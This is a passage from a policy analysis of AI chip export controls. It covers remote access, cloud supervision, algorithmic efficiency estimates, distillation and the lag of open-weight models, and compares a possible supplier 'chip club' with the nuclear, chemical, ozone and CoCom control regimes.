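People who see remote access as a gap in the controls point out that a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. If the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can do, it makes little sense to stop them from buying 10,000 chips but let them rent the same number abroad.

The Institute for Progress's figures imply that China owns about 3.6 million H100-equivalents and will own 6 million by the end of 2027. If closing the gap stopped all renting now and China's own stock grew steadily, China would need roughly five months to get back to today's total of 4.6 million, including rented chips. That is close to the six months in ChinaTalk's title. The actual delay should be shorter, because BIS may grant licences and the rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

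A five- or six-month delay in compute may also set Chinese models back by less than that. ServerNews reports that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress attributes this small gap partly to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

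Renting out AI chips lets the supplier keep control that it would lose by selling them. The chips stay in the data centre, where the provider can see how many a customer uses and switch them off. If the supplier sells them instead, they add to the buyer's stock for years, and no later change of policy can bring them back.

| | Chip sold | Chip rented | Enrichment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the equipment | Customer | Cloud company | Enrichment company |
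| What the supplier can observe | Little, unless the chip reports its location | Number of chips, hours, power and network traffic | Amount and enrichment of all uranium delivered |
| What a cut-off stops | Future deliveries | All further use, at once | Future deliveries |
| What the customer keeps | The chips | Any model already downloaded | Uranium already delivered |

Renting also undercuts the commercial argument for selling H200s to China, since Chinese developers can write software for Nvidia's chips on rented ones too. DeepSeek already plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, Singh reports, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. A complete ban on renting would push more of these companies towards Huawei, which may be why ChinaTalk writes that Xi Jinping might not mind the rule.

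American officials made little use of these advantages while Chinese companies were renting chips in Southeast Asia. A provider's ability to observe customers does little for security if nobody requires it to monitor them or report what it sees. The chips' location also matters. Carnegie suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. The customers who most need monitoring may therefore avoid the places where renting chips to them is safest.

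On balance, renting out chips under supervision is safer than selling them, and a club should prefer it for customers it would not trust with their own chips. For training, unsupervised renting is not much better than selling, because the customer can take the finished model elsewhere. Cutting off access works better against inference, at least if the customer has no other chips to run the model on.

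### What supervision depends on

Controlling remote use depends on the cloud provider being honest. Chinese customers may bring in much of its revenue, so it could lose a great deal by reporting them. It may also divert the chips itself. Epoch AI describes growing evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies, and Megaspeed's missing chips may be an example. Uranium enrichment is easier to supervise because only a few companies do it, governments own much of the industry, and the IAEA inspects many of the plants. A chip club would have to supervise far more companies, so it should license the cloud providers that serve restricted customers and count their chips.

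The club also needs power over the provider. Britain can order Urenco's British plant to stop a delivery, but the United States cannot directly switch off a Malaysian data centre. It can threaten to withhold future chips, but that gives it little leverage over an owner that plans to buy no more. The club could allow large rentals to restricted customers only from data centres in member countries, or in countries that agree by treaty to enforce a cut-off.

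The US rule gives customers some reason to use American data centres, because chips there were never exported and so fall outside it. But this means a Chinese company can now rent chips in Virginia without the checks that apply in Malaysia, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A club that steers customers towards its members' data centres needs similar rules for those data centres.

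Providers must also know who their customers are, including the companies behind an intermediary. The American limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a single provider might not know how much a customer rents in total. A shared register of large customers would let the club add up a company's rentals across providers. There is a precedent for sharing information about buyers, since the Australia Group's members already tell one another about licences they have refused, but a register of approved customers would be much larger than a record of refusals.

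Officials also need to learn of a training run before it ends, because a provider cannot recall a model that the customer has downloaded. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s would take about 80 days. Monthly reports would give officials two chances to intervene before the run ended. Annual audits might not discover it until long after the customer had left.

Privacy is the hardest condition to meet. Hospitals, banks and governments use cloud services, and few of them would accept a provider that reads their data. Some large cloud companies also develop AI models, so they may compete with their customers. The H100 and later Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, which protects honest customers but also prevents the provider from seeing what a suspicious one is doing.

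Cloud providers can learn a lot about how customers use their chips without reading the customers' code or data. They know how many chips each customer uses because they bill for them, and they can see how long the chips run and how much data passes between them. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training a large model. A club could require providers to report these measurements only above a set amount of compute, which would exempt most hospitals and small businesses. If the measurements looked suspicious, an independent auditor could examine the customer's programs under a duty of confidentiality and tell the government only whether the customer had kept to the terms of its licence.

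## Estimating how fast better algorithms weaken the controls

Supervising large clusters protects people only if dangerous AI models need large clusters. Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, an improvement researchers call *algorithmic efficiency*. A limit that stops a developer today may therefore not stop it in three years, even if nobody smuggles chips.

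### Substitutes in the three clubs

Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol. As manufacturers switched to refrigerants, propellants and cleaning methods that did far less damage to the ozone layer, fewer buyers stood to lose from a ban, so governments found it easier to tighten the limits.

Substitutes weaken any control list for chemicals, because a weapon maker who cannot buy one precursor may be able to make the same agent from another. The Australia Group can respond by adding the alternative to its list, and officials can stop unlisted chemicals if they have reason to suspect the buyer.

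Better algorithms resemble the alternative precursors, because they deliver the same AI capability from fewer chips. They are harder to control, though, because an algorithm is knowledge that spreads through papers, published code and people who change jobs, so a chip club has no shipment to license. The club can only lower its limit on chips. Nobody sells the equivalent of a CFC replacement, which would be a chip that served ordinary customers well but could not train or run a dangerous model.

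Better bomb designs weaken nuclear controls less than better algorithms weaken chip controls. A bomb needs enough fissile material to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and although designers have reduced the amount since 1945, physical limits keep it in the kilograms. The IAEA can therefore keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its measure of a significant loss.

Nobody knows of a similar minimum for compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could probably no longer control AI through compute if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, but it gives no date for that. Governments can search for untracked chips, but they can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as only difficult to reverse.

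### Three estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers usually express efficiency gains as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same capability as it would have needed a year earlier.

The estimate of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023, tested on how well they predicted the words in two standard collections of text. They used a statistical formula to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

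Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then had to work out how much of a model's score came from compute alone. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They assumed that:

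capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across the three families, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

Because *k* is in an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third family's result but found no good reason to drop it.

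The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses only those that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. For each level, the author drew a line through these records and measured how steeply it fell. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year. An average that weights the levels by the author's judgement gives a factor of 60, which means that the compute needed halves every two months.

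| Estimate | Models | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023, initial training only | About 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on a combined scale | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast for the following year) |

### Why the estimates differ

Unlike the first two, the third estimate tracks the fewest resources needed to repeat what another developer has already done. Whoever repeats it knows that the goal is reachable and can learn from the first developer's model. A club needs this rate to estimate when restricted buyers will catch up, although it is the least certain of the three.

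The 2024 study also ends before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that this change alone improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as using roughly ten times the compute would have. But developers also prepare their models for popular tests, so part of the measured progress may not carry over to other work.

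The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and one critic calculated that the true rate could be far lower. One of the study's co-authors, who wrote the Epoch AI article, accepts that this criticism is potentially devastating. His best guess is now a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

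Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between companies. Across 809 models, they found that methods shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Even after allowing for release date, some models used compute 41 times more efficiently than others from the same company. A club should worry about the best developer, and with that much variation, a yearly factor that describes the average developer is a poor guide to the best one.

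Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment that compared old and new model designs and old and new training text. The better text accounted for most of the improvement. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new training data and practice tasks, which trailing developers, often in China, buy later at a steep discount.

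### A cluster that shrinks each year

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, an amount that the largest training runs have probably now passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It allows 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its full speed, which is typical of a large training run, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.08 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The developer therefore needs:

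10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500 H100s

To reach the same capability a year later, it can divide that number by the yearly factor.

| Years from now | Factor of 3 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 10,800 | 5,400 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 | 130 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | 8 |

The US limit on remote access is about 750 H100s. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 a year, the cluster shrinks below that limit after 3.4 years. At a factor of 6 it takes 2.1 years, and at 16 it takes 16 months. At a factor of 60 it would take 11 months, though nobody should expect such a steep fall to continue across every cluster size. A developer willing to train for longer than 90 days could get within the limit sooner. After three years at a factor of 3, the job needs 1,200 chips to finish in 90 days, but 750 chips could finish it in under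 five months.

The club could lower its limit to keep up, but not for long. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 750 chips would have to fall to 250 after one year and 28 after three. By then, the limit would apply to any business that rents four ordinary AI servers.

The existing limit already allows a customer to train a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.2, which it released in December 2025. At 40 per cent of full speed, 757 H100s could do that much work in about 160 days. V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores 126 and took five times as much compute to train. A developer that stayed within the limit would have little compute left for the experiments that come before a final training run, so the whole project would take longer than 160 days.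 The limit keeps customers from matching the frontier models of late 2026, but it is much less reliable at keeping them from matching those of 2024.

### Downloading a model instead of training one

A buyer with too few chips to train a model can download an open-weight one instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far such models lag behind the leading closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on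 the simulated attack. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also warns that the open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Besides the lag, it matters to a club that a developer cannot withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them, and that users can remove the safeguards.

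Across all kinds of tasks, Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier analysis. Open models have not been catching up on this broader measure, though they have come closer in hacking.

Test scores can understate how far trailing models lag behind the leaders in practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that caused a sensation in January 2025. It also claims that two Chinese open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. If both claims are right, the practical lag used to be longer than the tests suggested and has since shortened.

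Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei could still be right, since a model can do well on general tests but be weaker at hacking.

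### Distillation and the evidence from DeepSeek

The companies that publish these models can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's performance using 3 per cent of the training compute.

DeepSeek tested the method using its own model, R1. It took two copies of a medium-sized model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. It had one copy practise on problems and learn from the results, and trained the other on answers from R1. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, the first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second solved 73 per cent. Training on R1's answers also took less compute than the long course of practice.

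How much DeepSeek owes to American models is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to judge. Epoch AI's data show that the general trend in efficiency does not fully explain DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an estimated eighth of the compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall by only a third in three months, and even a sixtyfold yearly improvement would not reduce it to an eighth. Unless the compute estimates are off, DeepSeek must have had better methods than Anthropic, learned from other companies' models, or both.

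Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but does not give access to a higher one. This favours the leader, because a follower that relies on distillation needs somebody else to train a stronger model first. The usual efficiency figures also leave out the compute used to train that stronger model, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it is.

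A chip club has little power over either kind of copying. Its members could require their own developers to test models before publishing the parameters, and to investigate customers who collect answers in bulk. But several of the strongest open models come from China, and the club's rules would not stop Chinese companies from publishing more of them.

### Leaders gain from efficiency too

Supporters of compute controls reply that better algorithms help everyone, including the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the *access effect*, which lets more people reach a given level of capability, from the *performance effect*, which lets each developer get more from the compute it already has. If one company has 100,000 chips, another has 1,000, and a new method triples the efficiency of both,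 the first still has 100 times as much effective compute. It will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

The argument holds if the club's members want to stay ahead of a rival. It also holds for dangers that a stronger model can counter. For example, a company with the best model can find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers with older models find them.

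The leader's advantage gives less protection where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a weaker model that helps to design a toxic agent for which even a much better model might not find a cure. The advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from further improvement. If some harmful task has such a ceiling, followers will eventually reach it, however many chips the leader has.

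The leader may even gain more than the follower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed about an eighth of the compute used by the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extended to the largest models of 2023, the results suggest that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

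If that is right, a developer with few chips gains much less from new methods than the usual estimates imply. It may also miss some methods, because one that works only at large scale looks useless in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to models about 100,000 times as large. They also didn't test better data or distillation, which help small developers most. Mertens and colleagues, whose figures include both, found that the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years.

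A lasting shortage might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing. Under a long-term limit, they might instead develop methods that get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories do now, and a successful chip club would give every restricted developer a reason to try this.

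The case for controlling compute is strongest at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of compute behind them. Their data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, but their finding is consistent with the other evidence. A club can make it hard for a rival to lead, but it has much less effect on who can reproduce an older model.

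### How long a delay to plan for

The yearly factor gives a rough way to turn a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much training compute as a follower, the follower's compute grows by a factor *h* each year, and its efficiency improves by a factor *g*. It will match the leader's present model after:

delay in years = ln *R* ÷ ln(*g* × *h*)

The table assumes that the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock of chips has done recently.

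| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Delay if *g* is 3 | Delay if *g* is 6 | Delay if *g* is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| One-tenth | 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| One-sixteenth | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| One-hundredth | 27 months | 20 months | 15 months |

Stricter controls bring diminishing returns because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's. Cutting a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth only doubles the delay, and each halving adds two to four months. Stopping the follower's compute from growing lengthens the delay more. For a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and no new chips, the delay would be 12 to 30 months.

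The actual lags are shorter than the table suggests. By the earlier estimate, China has a sixteenth of America's training compute but trails by only about six and a half months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's hacking performance within four to seven months. Copying probably explains much of why the lags are shorter. The club isn't responsible for the whole lag, because American developers would have some lead in money and experience even without export controls.

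Barnett is more pessimistic about halting AI development everywhere. He thinks governments that wanted to hold it back for more than a few months would also have to restrict research, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. That might work while few people can advance the frontier, but it would fail once AI systems could do the research themselves. A supplier club has no authority over what scientists study, and governments that joined to license chips are unlikely to give it that authority.

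A club should therefore plan for a delay of six months to a year against a large rival that makes some of its own chips and can learn from other companies' models. Against a small group that has to train a model from scratch, the delay is two to three and a half years on the central estimates and about one year on the catch-up estimates. This longer delay ends when somebody publishes an equally capable model, which currently happens within four to seven months for hacking. Members need to decide in advance how to use the time. They could, for instance, give defenders of hospitals, banks and power grids early access to the best closed models.

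## Choosing members and keeping them together

Even a short delay depends on the main suppliers following the rules, and each could earn money by breaking them. The older clubs discouraged violations with rules about refusals, outsiders, money and voting. But present chip controls try to hold back China, one of the largest countries in the trade, and the older clubs' founders did not design their rules for that purpose.

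### Refusing a buyer without losing the sale to another member

Australia Group members report their refusals to one another and follow a *no-undercut* rule, so that a refused buyer cannot simply turn to another member. A member that receives an application for an "essentially identical" export must consult the government that refused the earlier one before granting a licence. An export counts as essentially identical if it involves the same chemical or organism, or equipment of similar performance, and is going to the same recipient. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has had a similar rule for dual-use goods since 1992.

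The rule that members honor each other's refusals matters most for borderline buyers. Suppose each of three suppliers would refuse such a buyer half the time, independently of the others. A buyer who can ask all three gets the goods seven times out of eight. If the first refusal binds the other suppliers, the buyer succeeds only half the time. In practice a refusal isn't fully binding, because each member makes the final decision on its own exports.

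A chip club could not copy word for word the Australia Group's rule against undercutting other members' refusals. The rule exempts refusals under catch-all controls, which rest on one government's suspicion of a buyer. The US limit on remote access is similar because it depends on what a data centre will do with its chips. The exemption would therefore leave out many of the refusals that matter. Rival chips are also never identical, so the club should compare them by their arithmetic and memory speeds.

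Undercutting is a bigger risk for machines and memory than for finished chips, because the United States has authority over nearly all the leading chip designers. American, Dutch and Japanese companies compete to sell chip-making machines, and Micron competes with South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in memory. In 2023, while China was investigating Micron, Washington reportedly asked South Korea to discourage both Korean companies from taking over any sales Micron lost. China later barred Micron's products from important infrastructure. A no-undercut rule applies to sales that a member refuses, so it would not have covered the sales Micron stood to lose to Chinese retaliation. The club needs a separate promise that members will not profit when a buyer's government punishes one of them.

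### Making it expensive to stay outside

In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's parties banned CFC imports from countries outside the treaty, and in 1993 they banned exports to those countries. They also restricted trade in refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Countries that stayed out lost more trade each time another country joined. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it also exported cars and refrigerators. It joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty usually give the trade restrictions as one of the main reasons.

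No government wanted to give up the CFC trade while others carried on. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol therefore set it to take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. They also let parties trade normally with a country outside the treaty if it could show it was meeting the same limits.

Both ideas suit a chip club. Its rules could take effect only once the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had all adopted them. Members could then treat any country with equivalent controls as a member.

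The United States has made a cruder threat against outsiders over chips. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and that foreign companies involved in it could face a trade blacklist or a temporary ban on receiving American exports. The United States will decide by itself which countries have been too tolerant, whereas the Protocol's parties agreed on their test and penalty together and published both in advance.

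### Money and extra time

Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to buy millions of refrigerators. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first and asked who would pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries pay into the fund, and a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. Donors agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

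That is about $320 million a year. A levy of less than 0.1 per cent on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise the same amount. A chip club could spend it on licensing officers, inspections and location checks in countries that cannot afford them. At $30,000 a chip, the club could instead buy about 10,700 chips a year for hospitals and universities in poorer countries.

Developing countries also had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, whereas industrial countries had to stop by 1996. A similar delay would backfire with chips, because a country with an extra decade to set up its export controls would become the obvious route for smugglers.

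The fund could win over China because refrigerator owners only wanted to keep food cold, and the substitutes for CFCs did that. A payment of this size would not persuade China to stop making AI chips, because its government regards making them as a matter of national security.

### Consensus and deadlock

The NSG and the Australia Group decide by consensus, so other members can't outvote a government on its own exports. But consensus also lets any member block a decision. India applied to join the NSG in 2016, but China objected because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and India is still not a member.

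The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has had worse trouble because Russia, a member, has blocked most additions to the control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members got around this by adopting the same new controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools in their national laws. The United States then waived its licence requirement for exports of these items to countries with matching controls.

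Majority voting, as in the Montreal Protocol, would avoid such deadlocks over technical limits. It works less well for admitting members, because a new member sees the club's information about suspicious buyers. A government that distrusts the newcomer and loses the vote can stop sharing what it knows.

### What suppliers outside a club can do

A. Q. Khan, the engineer who took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan was outside the NSG, and so were Dubai and Malaysia, where his associates worked. B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, placed orders and arranged shipping. SCOPE, a precision-engineering company in Malaysia, made 14 types of centrifuge part under a contract worth about $3.5 million. It said it did not know what the parts were for.

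In October 2003 the ship *BBC China* was carrying thousands of these centrifuge parts to Libya when American and British intelligence had it diverted to Italy. Libya, which had planned to install 10,000 centrifuges, gave up its weapons programme two months later.

Better membership alone would not have stopped Khan. His network also used companies in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, all NSG member countries by then. It divided the work so that few suppliers saw anything obviously meant for a bomb. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded by requiring every state to control such exports, but Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law until 2010.

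A similar network could not manufacture advanced chips, because a good machine shop can make centrifuge parts but not an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine or a modern processor. A country outside the club that has no chip industry can therefore only resell chips that members made. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are important again because so much of the trade passes through them. Their cooperation would help a chip club more than that of many countries that have strict laws but handle few chips.

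China could sell its own chips as well as resell those of others. Huawei reportedly offered small quantities of AI chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it has few chips to spare at present, but any growth would make China an alternative supplier to the club.

### The Soviet Union as a member, China as the target

The Soviet Union helped found the NSG because it too wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, especially to West Germany. It gave up little by accepting the rules, since it already had its own bombs, reactors and enrichment plants.

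The Soviet Union needed a concession before it would join the Montreal Protocol because its five-year plan included new CFC factories. The drafters let a country add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 baseline, provided it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below half a kilogram per head.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group asked the Soviet Union to help restrain other countries, and the Montreal Protocol required it to cut CFCs along with everyone else. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to keep China itself behind in AI. If China joined a club built on those controls, it would have to help enforce limits on Alibaba, Huawei and its own armed forces.

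China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It dominates the supply of several materials that chip and electronics makers need, and it can restrict some of them effectively without the help of other suppliers. It has banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban under a trade truce, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the new US chip rules.

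### CoCom, the embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer precedent for controls on China. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Lind and Mastanduno, compares it with today's chip controls. CoCom grew to 17 members, comprising most NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate their control lists but never signed a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down the discrimination against Soviet trade. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a listed item, which was much stricter than a no-undercut rule.

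CoCom's effect is hard to separate from the Soviet economy's own failings. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export-control work and was not a neutral source. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at this, so the same amount of leaked technology would help China more.

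They also expect control lists to grow, which makes enforcement harder and gives allies more reason to defect. American controls have expanded from fast chips in 2022 to memory in 2024 and rented computing power in 2026.

The third warning is about quarrels between allies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale came to light in 1987, the US Congress banned imports from the companies responsible. The United States had already tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Even Margaret Thatcher's government ordered British companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan dropped the pipeline ban within months.

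CoCom survived these quarrels for 45 years, even though its lists covered computers, machine tools, telecommunications and power equipment from many manufacturers. A club that controlled only high-bandwidth memory and a few kinds of chip-making machine would have far less to police.

But CoCom's members had less trade to lose than the Netherlands and Japan do now. In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales and around 40 per cent of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip-making machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments are also less worried about China's military than the United States is. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the allies' agreement is fragile and will last only if the United States keeps the controls selective and avoids punishing its partners' companies.

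### American legal reach and allied machine controls

CoCom needed its members' consent, but the United States now relies partly on the *foreign direct product rule*, which doesn't require consent. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they are a direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need a US licence even if no American company designed it. In 2020 the United States used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. National Law Review notes that the November 2026 regulation keeps the worldwide version of the rule for AI chips.

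In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this reach to foreign-made chip-making machines (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). It exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and many other allies, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption resembles the Montreal Protocol's treatment of countries that met its limits without joining, except that the US government alone decides which countries qualify.

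The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for the company's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and neither country's rules name China.

These controls took months to introduce, which gave China time to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Part of the increase came from older Chinese orders that ASML could fill because other customers had postponed theirs.

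In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement, which kept the machines under control but returned the export decision to the Netherlands, where ASML now applies for licences instead of in Washington.

The foreign direct product rule gives a club a way to deal with companies in member countries that ignore its decisions, but it is a poor substitute for membership. It gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American tools, and their governments have no vote on it. It also does little to stop a Chinese factory from supplying a Chinese customer, since neither expects US permission and both are already trying to do without American equipment.

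### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica comes closest to a chip club with many members. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to data centres. It began with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment reports that some observers have called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain.

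The founding text gives them no means of doing so. In the copy that the Lithuanian government published, the signatories "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They accept that it is important to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", which lets each government decide its own policy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

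On 15 November 2026 ten participants went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. VOA (2026) reports that they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The full text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, commits them to less than that. The signatories:

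- agree on broad descriptions of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure";
- affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor";
- resolve to set up working groups, of which five are proposed so far, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, supply-chain security hubs, and AI security.

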